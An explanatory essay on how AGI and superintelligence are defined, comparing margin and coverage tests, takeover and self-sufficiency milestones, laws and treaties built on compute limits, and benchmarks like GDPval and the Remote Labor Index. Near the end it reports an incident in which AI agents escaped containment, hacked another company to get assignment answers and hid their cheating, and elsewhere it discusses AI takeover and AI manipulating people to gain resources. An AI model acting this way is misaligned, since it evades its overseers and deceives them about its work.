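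Some professions admit only very talented people, so their median member is close to their best, and a margin of twice the gap between them would be small. To treat all tasks alike, the AI Futures Project uses a hypothetical median, the level the median professional would reach if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, had trained professionally for the task.

Since the median is zero on this scale, the AI must be three times as far above the median as the best human is. If the best human is one in a million, or about 4.75 standard deviations above the median, the AI must be about 14.3 above it. If ability followed a bell curve that far out, only one person in roughly 5 × 10⁴⁵ would be that good. No real population contains such a person, and the AI Futures Project tells readers to imagine sampling people without limit, for example from parallel Earths. The formula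 clarifies what the forecasters mean, but nobody could collect the data to apply it directly.

To make the milestones concrete, the forecasters imagine sending the AI to the present day, with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. A TED-AI could then fully automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States. It must be able to do any tenth of them at once with half of the country's computing power for AI. An ASI could automate the same 95 percent to the much higher standard. For TED-AI, this test looks easier to meet than the definition, since few employees are top experts.

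The ASI milestone thus requires both a margin and a share of tasks, and the share is lower than the usual 99 percent. This makes it stricter than a coverage definition in some cases and looser in others. An AI with a narrow lead in 99 percent of remote jobs would be superintelligent under a coverage definition but only a TED-AI under this scheme. An AI with an immense lead in 95 percent of remote jobs and no ability in the rest would be an ASI under this scheme but would fail a 99 percent threshold.

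### Beating an organisation

Comparing an AI with one person is awkward when the AI can run as many copies. *From AGI to ASI*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, avoids having to decide where one AI ends and a group begins by requiring an ASI to outperform large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. For a sense of scale, the paper describes groups that the ASI must reliably beat: tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and cultural resources of 2010. A group of 20,000 would put in 200,000 years of expert work, or about 5,000 full careers.

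The definition limits people to 2010 technology because the human standard would otherwise keep rising. People do better work with better tools and textbooks, and those tools include AI. If a human team could use the AI it was competing against, it could hand in the AI's answer as its own. The human score *h* would then never be lower than the AI's score *a*, and the AI could never win. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by first building one. The 2010 limit prevents this, and the paper adds that ten years would be too short for the group to build an ASI and then have it do the work.

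Bostrom also set a dated baseline in his 2014 book, where a collective superintelligence has to vastly outperform the organisations of the early twenty-first century. He observed that the idea means little without a date, because humanity may already be close to superintelligent by the standards of the Pleistocene. Its population has grown at least a thousandfold since then, and it has acquired writing and printing.

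However, fixing the date can make the test too easy for the AI in some fields and too hard in others. Biologists developed CRISPR, now a standard method of editing genes, in 2012, so a 2010 team would have to design a gene therapy without it. An AI that knew the later research could win partly because of what people had discovered since. In chess, programs were already stronger than any human by 2010, so the AI would have to beat experts who had those programs.

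The difficulty of meeting the standard also depends on how much large groups add. The paper counts the best result that people could achieve, whether from an outstanding individual or a group of the ideal size, so a badly run committee doesn't make the standard easier to meet. For some tasks the ideal size may be one. Bostrom doubted that an office building full of hack writers could produce *In Search of Lost Time*. It is less clear how much large groups add in science. One participant in *Superintelligence 5* reported that, by his count, important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, about as fast as the number of scientists grew. On those figures, adding scientists achieved almost nothing, and a field of 20,000 people would be little harder to beat than its best laboratory. A physicist replied that in his experience with graphene, a form of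 carbon one atom thick, the first experiments were simple and each later one was much harder. Modern scientists may therefore be achieving just as much against harder problems. If he is right, an AI that outperformed a whole field would have a far wider lead than one that outperformed its best member.

An AI could also beat an organisation without a wide lead over any individual. Suppose a company runs 20,000 copies of the imagined AI. Each copy is slightly better than the best specialist at 99 kinds of work, while a human expert is outstanding at one or two. The copies can share what they learn and don't get tired. On projects that don't need the hundredth skill, they might do far better than 20,000 people. *From AGI to ASI* raises a similar possibility for systems at the level of an average person. If computing power and efficiency kept growing tenfold a year, a company that could initially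 run 1,000 of them could run 100 million five years later. The paper leaves open whether that would amount to ASI. The answer depends on how many of the world's important problems can be divided into parts.

Another possible test is whether adding people to the AI's own work still improves the result, rather than whether the AI beats a separate group. This test is appealing because it identifies the point at which human help becomes useless, but its outcome depends on more than ability. An AI that has a second to answer gains nothing from an adviser who needs a minute, even if the adviser knows better. Conversely, an AI that could outperform any organisation might still plan a better wedding if it asked the couple what they wanted.

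### What to call expert-level AI

Writers who require a wide margin disagree about what to call an AI that only matches the best humans. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, classes it as "full" AGI. Such a system can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and can learn new skills and apply them in new areas. No person has had this kind of intelligence, which Aguirre compares to that of many top experts combined. His lower grades cover AI that works at the level of an average person ("human-competitive") or does most tasks as well as an expert ("expert-competitive"). Superintelligence goes beyond full AGI and outperforms collective human expertise. As a bare minimum, he suggests imagining many AIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, working together at 100 times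 human speed.

*From AGI to ASI* sets AGI much lower, at roughly the ability of the median human on most cognitive tasks. The paper describes an AI at expert level across a broad range of tasks as arguably already a form of superintelligence, though below its threshold for ASI.

| Source | An AI equal to top experts at nearly everything | What ASI requires beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (1998) | No special name | Being much smarter than the best brains |
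| Yudkowsky | Below strongly superhuman, except where its play is optimal | A significant lead, or optimal performance, in every domain |
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI | A further lead twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional |
| *From AGI to ASI* | Between AGI and ASI | Beating tens of thousands of coordinated experts |
| Keep the Future Human | Full AGI | Beating collective human expertise |

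If a company announced that it had built AGI, Aguirre's readers would expect a machine that could do any expert's job, while readers of the DeepMind paper would expect one about as capable as an average person. The meaning of "superintelligence" varies a little less across these schemes, since all of them require AI to surpass the best individuals.

### Tasks with a ceiling

An AI cannot beat people by a wide margin on a task they already do almost perfectly. If the best radiologist reads 98 out of 100 chest scans correctly, even an AI that makes no mistakes leads by only two points, so it could never win if a win required a margin of five. If the list included many tasks like this, no AI could ever qualify as superintelligent.

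Hard tasks can have limits of this kind too. Nobody, however intelligent, can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run. *From AGI to ASI* lists other limits that would apply to any ASI, including the speed of light, the imprecision of measurements and problems that no computer can solve. An AI's lead in speed is also limited, because it has to wait for real experiments when they can't be simulated accurately enough. For example, if a drug trial must follow patients for five years, an AI has to wait as long as people do for the results.

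Yudkowsky's answer is the "optimal" grade, which counts perfect performance as equal to a wide lead. That works for noughts and crosses, where a computer can check every possible game, but for most tasks nobody knows what perfect performance would be. His efficiency test is more flexible. An AI that gives a fair coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads has no lead over a sensible person, but it passes because nobody can improve on its estimate.

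A different reply is to change the scale. The radiologist makes 20 errors in 1,000 scans. An AI that made two would endanger a tenth as many patients, though its score would be only 1.8 percentage points higher. Odds show the difference better. The radiologist's odds of being right are 49 to 1, and the AI's are 499 to 1, about ten times as good. In the chess formula, a tenfold improvement in the odds is a lead of about 400 points. A margin expressed this way can keep growing as long as any errors remain. But the verdict then depends on the choice of scale, and an author who wanted a particular AI to qualify could choose the scale that favoured it.

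The ceiling on performance can also move when the boundaries of the task change. Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence trying hard to win at noughts and crosses might sabotage its opponent. Few people would call that being better at the game, but in business or war, people often use "strategy" to mean finding a move that nobody else considered part of the contest.

Most of these definitions can still be met if a few tasks have ceilings, because they require a lead only in "practically every" field or "virtually all" tasks. Good's definition covers all intellectual activities, so read literally it requires a machine to far surpass people even at noughts and crosses, which people can already play perfectly.

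### Judging work above one's own level

A wider margin may be harder for people to confirm. A chess player can recognise a slightly better move once someone has explained it. But a legal strategy or a work of philosophy far beyond anything humans have produced might look like a mistake to its readers, who would then mark it down.

This is less of a problem when the outcome settles the matter. A chess player can tell who won without understanding a program's moves. People can also see whether a forecast came true or a bridge stayed up, and a computer can check a proof that no mathematician could have found. Even then, direct comparison with people stops being informative once the lead is large enough. The best human could expect about one point from 1,000 games against a program with a 1,200-point rating lead, and a tenth of a point against one with a 1,600-point lead. Human results can barely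 distinguish the two programs, although the gap between them is as large as the gap between a champion and an ordinary professional might be. Rating systems avoid this problem by using games between programs and adding up the rating differences. The total is a fair measure of the lead over humans only if the skills that beat other programs are the ones that matter against people.

Machines can also help people see errors they would otherwise miss. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* observes that people can no longer detect a systematic weakness in a chess engine's moves "personally and without machine assistance". With a second engine, they often can. For this to work in other fields, the second AI has to be able to find the flaws and has to report them honestly.

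Novels, speeches and moral advice have no objective score. If readers prefer the best human novelist's work to the AI's, the AI's novel may be worse, or the readers may have failed to appreciate a masterpiece. *From AGI to ASI* limits its ASI to domains of "human interest and activity", which gives some reason to accept the readers' verdict, because a novel that no human can enjoy is hardly a success in such a domain. Scientific theories are different, because a theory can be correct and useful for decades before many people understand it.

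Yudkowsky's test is easier for the judges, who only have to try to improve on the AI's work. Engineers could suggest changes to its design for a power station, build models of both versions and compare them. If every change made the design worse, year after year, they would have good evidence that the AI was better than they were. They would not know by how much, because an AI that was only slightly but consistently better could produce the same record.

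## The case for judging by effects in the world

People who cannot tell how far ahead of them an AI is can still see what it does to wages or to the balance of power. Those who want to define superintelligence by such effects regard task scores as a proxy for them. If people care whether a machine drafts leases better than a solicitor, it is almost always because they care whether solicitors will still have work or whether people will still be in charge. A definition can name those consequences directly.

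Test scores are a useful proxy only when they change along with what they stand for, and sometimes they haven't. In the talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) describes how his team at Princeton University tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. The models' accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An employer who needed the work to be right every time gained much less than they would have expected from the scores.

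### Work and wages

Among the definitions that name an effect, the one in OpenAI's charter is the closest to counting tasks, because it compares AI with humans at "most economically valuable work". People still disagree about whether the same model meets it. The writer Dean Ball said that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three forecasters in the 2023 debate about remote jobs, disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, because people do useful things that the model could not, such as managing a profitable vending machine.

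The charter also leaves open whether AI has to be doing the work or only has to be better at it. Another candidate definition, AI that makes human labour obsolete, removes this doubt, because official statistics would show that employers had stopped hiring. But employment does not depend only on how well AI performs. According to Narayanan, AI came close to human quality in translation almost a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, partly because there is no limit to how much people might want translated. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted about ten years ago that radiologists would be more or less extinct within five years. There are now more of them, and they have taken up AI with enthusiasm. A coverage definition might have counted AI as close to beating humans at translation years before it had any visible effect on translators'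 jobs.

Jobs can also disappear for other reasons. Narayanan and his colleagues looked at companies that had blamed AI for layoffs of software engineers. Every one of them was under financial pressure, and AI was the more convenient explanation. A definition that relied on job losses would need to distinguish the effect of AI from that of an ordinary recession.

### Taking control

Employment matters less to someone whose main fear is that AI will take control from humanity. For them, the milestone is when AI could do so if it tried. That might come early, if a few dangerous skills are enough, or late, if people still control the army and the power stations after AI can do most jobs. Nobody can safely test whether AI has reached this point, so unless a takeover happens, experts have to infer what an AI could do from what it has done so far.

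Cotra works on the risk of AI takeover and considered using a takeover milestone, but she found it confusing, partly because it is unclear what counts as a takeover. In January 2026 she proposed a substitute. She had little interest in debating whether AGI had already arrived, since the term "practically begs to be watered down". She wrote that people can use the same phrase, such as "virtually all" cognitive tasks, and picture very different machines. She thinks the most reliable way to describe an extreme ability is to spell out the consequences that made someone want to forecast it.

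Her milestone is a completely self-sufficient AI population. By this she means a set of AI systems, with their chips, power supply and robots, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

Just to keep running, the AIs would have to repair the buildings and power stations their chips depend on. They could multiply for a while by making their software more efficient, which would fit more copies on the same hardware. After that they would need to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build facilities to house and power them. Over the long run they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials and protect themselves against disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra expects this to require science far beyond what people have discovered.

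The milestone is directly related to the danger she studies, because an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. She doesn't suggest that people are safe until then, since AI might control the world while still depending on humans for some physical work, or it might trick or force people into building what it lacked.

This test is harder than a coverage definition in that it includes physical work, but easier in that the AIs would not have to write good novels or negotiate well, since no people would be left to read the novels or negotiate with. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. She suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would find that forecast crazy. She considers this an advantage of the milestone, because it reveals a disagreement that the word "AGI"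 hides.

### The limits of possible technology

Some people go further and drop the comparison with humans altogether. They define superintelligence as technological maturity, the point at which AI can build nearly everything that the laws of physics allow. An AI that does every human job is then only an AGI. It counts as one because it could continue technological progress indefinitely without human help, whereas an ASI would have reached the end of that progress. Someone who uses the words this way can expect AGI within ten years and ASI much later. The remaining steps might be slow, or AGIs might decide that building something so much more capable than themselves was too dangerous.

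The advantage of this definition is that the endpoint doesn't depend on how clever humans are. But nobody knows where most of the limits are, so nobody could tell how close an AI had come to them. The weather is one of the few clear cases. Narayanan points out that chaos makes it impossible to predict precisely a year ahead. He believes that a surprising number of tasks have similar limits and that people already perform them about as well as possible. The limits of medicine or materials are much harder to calculate. The blogger Scott Alexander avoids this difficulty with a test based on speed, a century of technological progress in one year.

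Technological maturity would also make a poor warning sign, because an AI could take over the world and run it for decades without counting as superintelligent by that standard.

### Whether a milestone can be vague

The philosopher Toby Ord has defended forecasting the effects that matter even if nobody can define them exactly. He compares AGI to a cloud and superintelligence to whatever is above the cloud. Both ideas are useful from a distance but less so close up. For his own forecasts, he uses the point when a system is capable enough to change civilisation dramatically. Examples include a system that could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, one that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or one that has doubled the world's rate of technological progress.

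A critic replied that these examples differ greatly and that each is vague. People could disagree for years about whether AI was able to take over, as they have about AGI. It is also unclear how to distinguish a permanently unemployable person from one who is merely unemployed. The critic warned that these milestones, too, would become less useful as they got closer.

Ord agreed that his examples were vague and might not happen together. But he makes forecasts to know how long people have to prepare, for instance by solving the problem of making AI safe or by agreeing to pause its development, and he knew of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose. If he forecast the year in which AI could replace 99 percent of remote workers, he would need a second forecast to connect that year with the deadline for preparing. He would also have to estimate how difficult the last 1 percent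 of jobs were. People may reserve some of those jobs for humans because of legal responsibility or personal relationships, reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI is.

Ord's argument is convincing for someone making plans. A student deciding whether to spend five years training as a safety researcher is helped more by a rough date for the event that matters to that decision than by an exact date for a different one. The argument is less convincing for forecasters who want to compare their views, because they may disagree only about what "dramatic" means. They could avoid this problem by forecasting when AI will reach a measurable level of ability, then estimating the chance of a takeover at that level.

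Cotra's milestone is more definite than Ord's, but it would still be hard to tell exactly when it had been reached. She expects a period in which AIs do most of the research, many robots are at work, and people still do odd jobs along the supply chain. During that period, nobody would be sure whether the AIs could manage without the people.

### Delay and power

Effects depend on regulation, adoption and physical resources as well as on AI. Let *T*(capable) be the date when AI becomes able to produce some effect, and *D* the delay before the effect happens. Then

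*T*(effect) = *T*(capable) + *D*

Two forecasters can both answer 2040 while disagreeing about when the capability will arrive and how long the delay will be. One might expect the capability in 2030 and a delay of ten years, and the other might expect it in 2038 and a delay of two. A permanent ban on AI doctors would make the delay, *D*, infinite for medicine without making AI any worse at it.

Narayanan expects long delays between a technical advance and its full economic effect. He describes four stages: the models improve, companies turn them into products, some people adopt the products, and finally whole industries reorganise around them. The last stage is the slowest. When electricity arrived, factory owners tried to put electric generators where their steam engines had been, and it didn't work. They took 40 years to learn how to lay out a factory around power that could go anywhere,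 and they had to change how they hired and trained workers. In medicine, trials for a new treatment often involve thousands of people and last 10 to 15 years.

He thinks today's models are good enough to transform the economy over the next couple of decades, even if they never improve. If he is right, someone who defines superintelligence by economic growth might announce its arrival in the 2040s because people had learned to make better use of the models of 2026.

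Cotra accepts that her milestone depends on deployment and calls this "a feature rather than a bug". She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay them by more than a couple of years. She argues that anyone who expects longer delays has a real disagreement with her about the future, which a forecast ought to reveal. Her estimate conflicts less with Narayanan's than it first appears to, because hers concerns AI companies and their suppliers, while many of his examples come from factories, medicine and law. AI could run the whole business of making AI while courts still insisted on human lawyers. But her supply chain includes mines and power plants, where she relies on AI companies being able to take over the work of slow suppliers.

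In their essay on AI as a "normal technology", quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor separate capability from power, two ideas that the word "superintelligence" combines. Capability is what a system can do, and power is how far it can change the world around it. A brilliant strategist in a locked cell, for example, has capability but little power. Task scores measure only capability. To take over a country or put its workforce out of a job, an AI would also need power, which people can give or withhold. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour unnecessary. They expect more and more of people's work to consist of directing and controlling AI.

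If they are right, the takeover definition describes an AI's circumstances as well as the AI itself. The same system might be able to seize control of a country that had put it in charge of the banks and the electricity grid, but not of a country that had kept it away from both. The two sides disagree about whether people can stop a capable AI from gaining power. Cotra allows that an AI might get the infrastructure it lacks by manipulating or coercing people, so enough capability would lead to power. Narayanan thinks people can prevent this through policy, above all by refusing to let AI own and run companies, and by using AI to improve their own abilities. He expects a race between people with AI tools and AI acting alone, and believes people can win it. The DeepMind researchers, by contrast, compare AI with people limited to the technology of 2010.

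### Rules that apply before the event

Legislators who want to prevent an effect, such as an AI takeover, cannot rely on a test that is met only after it happens. Coverage has a milder form of this problem, because testers can measure it only after a company has built the AI. If the law bans developing superintelligence, the company may have broken it before anyone knows.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that governments have to act before training. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes a full draft of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. Once a dangerous system exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as how companies train it, and they cannot recall the model if its developer has published it.

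The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from October 2025 with more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be done safely and controllably. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which requires both a significant margin and almost complete coverage of tasks. The organisers' press release, the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, leaves out "significantly" and replaces "essentially all" with "most". An AI that narrowly beat everyone at 60 percent of tasks would be superintelligent according to the press release but not the petition. Neither definition includes a way to measure whether an AI meets it, though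 a petition can do without one because it isn't legally enforceable.

A bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a month earlier, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, is more detailed. An artificial superintelligence must have three characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
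- It can match or exceed human performance across "most domains or tasks".
- It can potentially change its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

The second requirement is a coverage test that counts ties with humans as wins, and the third concerns a possible effect. Because a system must meet all three, an AI that outperformed everyone but could not modify itself would not meet the definition. Sanders and Casar's bill bans a system that meets either of its two tests.

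However, developers' duties under the U.S. Senate bill depend on how much computing power they use to train a system, not on whether it is superintelligent. A company has to take part in a federal testing programme if it trains a system with more than 10²⁶ operations (elementary calculations), and the fine for breaking the rules is at least $1 million a day. The definition of superintelligence only tells officials what to watch for and report to Congress. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomes the bill but points out that it requires disclosure only before a company releases a system, not before the company trains it or uses it internally. A company could therefore be using a superintelligence internally before the government knew about it.

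The draft treaty defines superintelligence by an effect, as any AI whose abilities are so far above human that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". In the introduction to the same paper, Scher and colleagues instead define it by margin, as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Inspectors could not test for the ability to destroy humanity, so the working rules again limit computing power. Countries would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. If a developer broke these limits without permission, the treaty's members would assume that it was trying to build superintelligence, whatever its stated purpose.

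Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI can do, but nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it. They therefore propose limiting computing power, which they call "an available proxy", and compare this limit to the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A numerical limit leaves countries less room to argue over definitions.

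| Text | What counts as superintelligence | Measurable substitute |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Significantly better than all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | None |
| U.S. Senate bill | Long autonomous work, human level or better at most tasks, and a possible escape from control | 10²⁶ training operations |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | 10²² operations for monitoring, 10²⁴ for a ban |
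| Bill by Sanders and Casar | Human level or better across a broad range of tasks, or able to disempower humanity | None in the official summary |

Computing power is easier to count than coverage, but the same amount produces more ability every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and a company could then build it without coming near the Senate bill's threshold. To deal with this, the treaty restricts research into better training methods and lets officials change the limits. Its limit also starts a hundred times lower than the bill's, so it would forbid companies to train some models no larger than those already in public use in 2025. Small groups of chips could remain unmonitored. Sixteen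 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10²² operations in about a week, so they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴.

Sanders and Casar's bill tries to act early by other means. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit their plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. To the same end, the bill would ban precursor characteristics, such as the capacity to deceive humans. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Sanders's announcement of the bill lends this objection some support. According to Axios, he referred to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find the answers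 to their assignment. The agents also tried to deceive the people in charge of them by hiding their cheating.

If the early measures failed, the new federal agency that Sanders and Casar propose would have to supervise the superintelligence's destruction. It could probably do so if the system merely matched people across a broad range of tasks. But a system that met the bill's other test would, by definition, be able to overthrow the government trying to destroy it.

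## What counts as an intellectual task and how much it weighs

Coverage is the total weight of the intellectual tasks on which an AI beats humans, so it can't be calculated until someone has listed the tasks and weighted them. By contrast, governments can count the operations in a training run without deciding what a task is.

Suppose an AI wins 90 of the 100 tasks on a list that gives every task equal weight, so its coverage is 90 percent. The list's editor then decides that the 90 tasks it won are too broad and divides each into 11 parts. "Draft a lease", for example, becomes "draft the rent clause", "draft the repairs clause" and nine other tasks. If the AI wins every part, its coverage rises to 990 out of 1,000, or 99 percent, though the AI has not changed. If the editor had instead divided the ten lost tasks in the same way, and the AI had lost every part, its coverage would have fallen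 to 90 out of 200, or 45 percent.

This can happen without any bias in the editing. If the editor divides each of the hundred tasks into 11 parts, and the AI fails each of the ten lost tasks because of a single part, it wins 1,090 of the 1,100 parts, or 99.1 percent. Dividing tasks finely therefore favours an AI that fails whole tasks because of small parts.

One remedy is to weight tasks by something that splitting leaves unchanged, such as working time. The 11 parts of a lease together take as long as the whole lease, so they have the same total weight, and an AI that wins them all gains nothing from the split. But several measures have this property, and they give different results. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) puts the United States at about 1.7 million software engineering jobs, with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs, with median pay of roughly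 $70,000. If a list contained only these two occupations, and an AI won the first and lost the second, its coverage would depend on the weights as follows.

| Weight | Software engineering | Writing | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for each occupation | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Number of jobs | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| Total pay | 90% | 10% | 90% |

Each of these weights can be reasonable, depending on the purpose. Total pay is useful for estimating how much of the economy AI could take over, while equal weights are better for measuring the range of things it can do.

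### Lists of occupations

The US Department of Labor's O*NET database describes occupations and their tasks, and rates each task for relevance, importance and frequency. This makes it the closest thing to a ready-made set of weighted tasks. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, used it to build a test for OpenAI.

GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product. These occupations have the highest total pay in their sectors among those that are mostly digital, meaning that at least 60 percent of their tasks, weighted by O*NET ratings, are digital. Workers in the 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work, for a total of 1,320. The average task takes an expert seven hours. In one, a supervisor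 at a private investigation firm has to compile a report on an insurance claim from the notes of two field investigators.

To grade an AI on GDPval, other professionals in the same occupation compare its work with a human expert's, without being told which is which. In the first round of tests, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied on 47.6 percent of tasks. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 won or tied on 84.9 percent, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that this was a record. OpenAI did not include GDPval in the results it published with *GPT-6 Astra* in September.

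Counting ties makes a large difference to the score. In February 2026 the top score was 74 percent, made up of 60 percent wins and 14 percent ties. A definition that requires AI to beat the expert would count only the wins. The expert is an experienced professional, not the best in the field, so even a perfect score would fall short of what most definitions of superintelligence require.

Pay determines which occupations enter GDPval but does not otherwise affect the score, because every occupation supplies the same number of tasks. The score also depends on the mix of tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won only 14 percent of the tasks that called for plain text but 48 percent of those that called for a PowerPoint presentation. The model's win rate would be about 21 percent on a list made up of four fifths plain-text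 tasks and one fifth presentations, and about 41 percent if the proportions were reversed. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so the file format may not be the cause of the gap.

### What GDPval leaves out of a job

The main criticism of GDPval is that its tasks omit much of what a job involves. In a review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that each task comes with all the relevant information and nothing else. An office worker usually has to find the right files among hundreds of irrelevant ones, ask what the client meant, and remember the company's policies. In GDPval, the AI receives one set of instructions and submits one piece of work, and it can't ask questions or respond to comments.

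They also found that about 5 percent of the tasks are set in a period that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if it were still to come. A model that can look up what happened has an easier task than the human expert had, so scores can rise over time even if models don't improve.

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They excluded tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or communication between people, and models did worse when given less context. The 60 percent rule also allows up to 40 percent of an occupation's work, by weight, to be non-digital, and GDPval has no manual tasks. An AI could therefore win every GDPval task for an occupation and still be unable to do up to two fifths of the work.

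Suppose half of a job's hours go to self-contained tasks and half to finding out what people want and coordinating with colleagues. An AI that beats humans on 85 percent of the first half and 30 percent of the second has about 58 percent coverage, weighted by hours. GDPval would measure only the self-contained tasks, giving 85 percent.

Brand and Burnham still expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness. They think an AI with near-perfect results on such tests would change office work much as coding agents have changed programming, but would not replace whole jobs. They expect that people would spend less time producing things and more time delegating and checking.

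Epoch AI compares relying on tests like GDPval to searching under a streetlight, because researchers tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade. As an alternative, an Epoch AI author gave early 2026 models three tasks from their own job. One was to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which is tedious and takes the author about two hours. The agent ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to one site but made up the footnotes. Epoch AI tried newer models on its own work in November 2026, so these results don't show what AI can do now. They do show how easily a list of professional tasks can omit dull tasks that a job depends on.

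### Paid freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients on Upwork, rather than asking experts to invent tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the collection has 240 projects from 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000. In one, a jeweller's client wants a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. In another, the freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds.

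Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best AI succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later scores of 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, or about 38 of the 240 projects. Some reports from July 2026, such as 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), give Fable 5 a score of 16.1 percent, which is based on the 218 projects evaluated before US export controls interrupted the evaluation.

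GPT-5.5 matches or beats professionals on 84.9 percent of tasks in GDPval and 6.3 percent in the Remote Labor Index, though both test paid digital work. Part of the gap comes from the kind of work. The index includes only projects whose results evaluators can see or hear, so it leans towards design, animation and music, while most GDPval tasks involve research and writing. The index's projects are also longer, averaging 29 hours.

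Someone who combined the two tests to get a broader list would still have to choose the weights.

| Weight | GDPval's share | Remote Labor Index's share | GPT-5.5's combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for each task | 85% | 15% | 73% |
| Human working hours | 57% | 43% | 51% |
| Equal for each test | 50% | 50% | 46% |

These figures assume that GPT-5.5's published scores hold for every task in each test, and the middle row also assumes that the model does equally well on long and short tasks. The second assumption is roughly true for the Remote Labor Index, where the Center for AI Safety found that a model's success rate does not fall, and may rise slightly, as projects take humans longer. Models fail at some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but finish hours' worth of coding in minutes. Human hours measure how much labour automating a task would save,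 but they are a poor guide to how hard the task is for an AI.

Another problem with market-based weights is that AI changes the market. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed more than two million Upwork contracts from 2021 to early 2026. Demand fell by about 7 percent in the job categories most exposed to language models, and clients turned towards cheaper freelancers. If clients' spending sets the weights, those categories now count for less.

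A larger change could distort coverage badly. Suppose AI wins every task in a group that accounts for half of clients' spending, and none of the other tasks. Its coverage is 50 percent. Competition from AI then cuts the price of the first group by nine tenths, while the amount of work stays the same. That group now accounts for 5 of every 55 dollars spent, so coverage drops to about 9 percent even though AI still wins the same tasks. Fixing the weights at a stated date prevents this, as the word "current" fixed the jobs in the 2023 question about remote work.

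### Tests of human mental abilities

Task lists based on economic value leave out anything nobody pays for. *A Definition of AGI*, from October 2025, relies on psychology instead. It divides human cognition into ten broad abilities and gives each 10 percent of the score to reward breadth. The test items are often simple for people. For example, the AI has to say what happens if someone drops a glass bottle on concrete, remember a story, or keep a beat.

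| Ability (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

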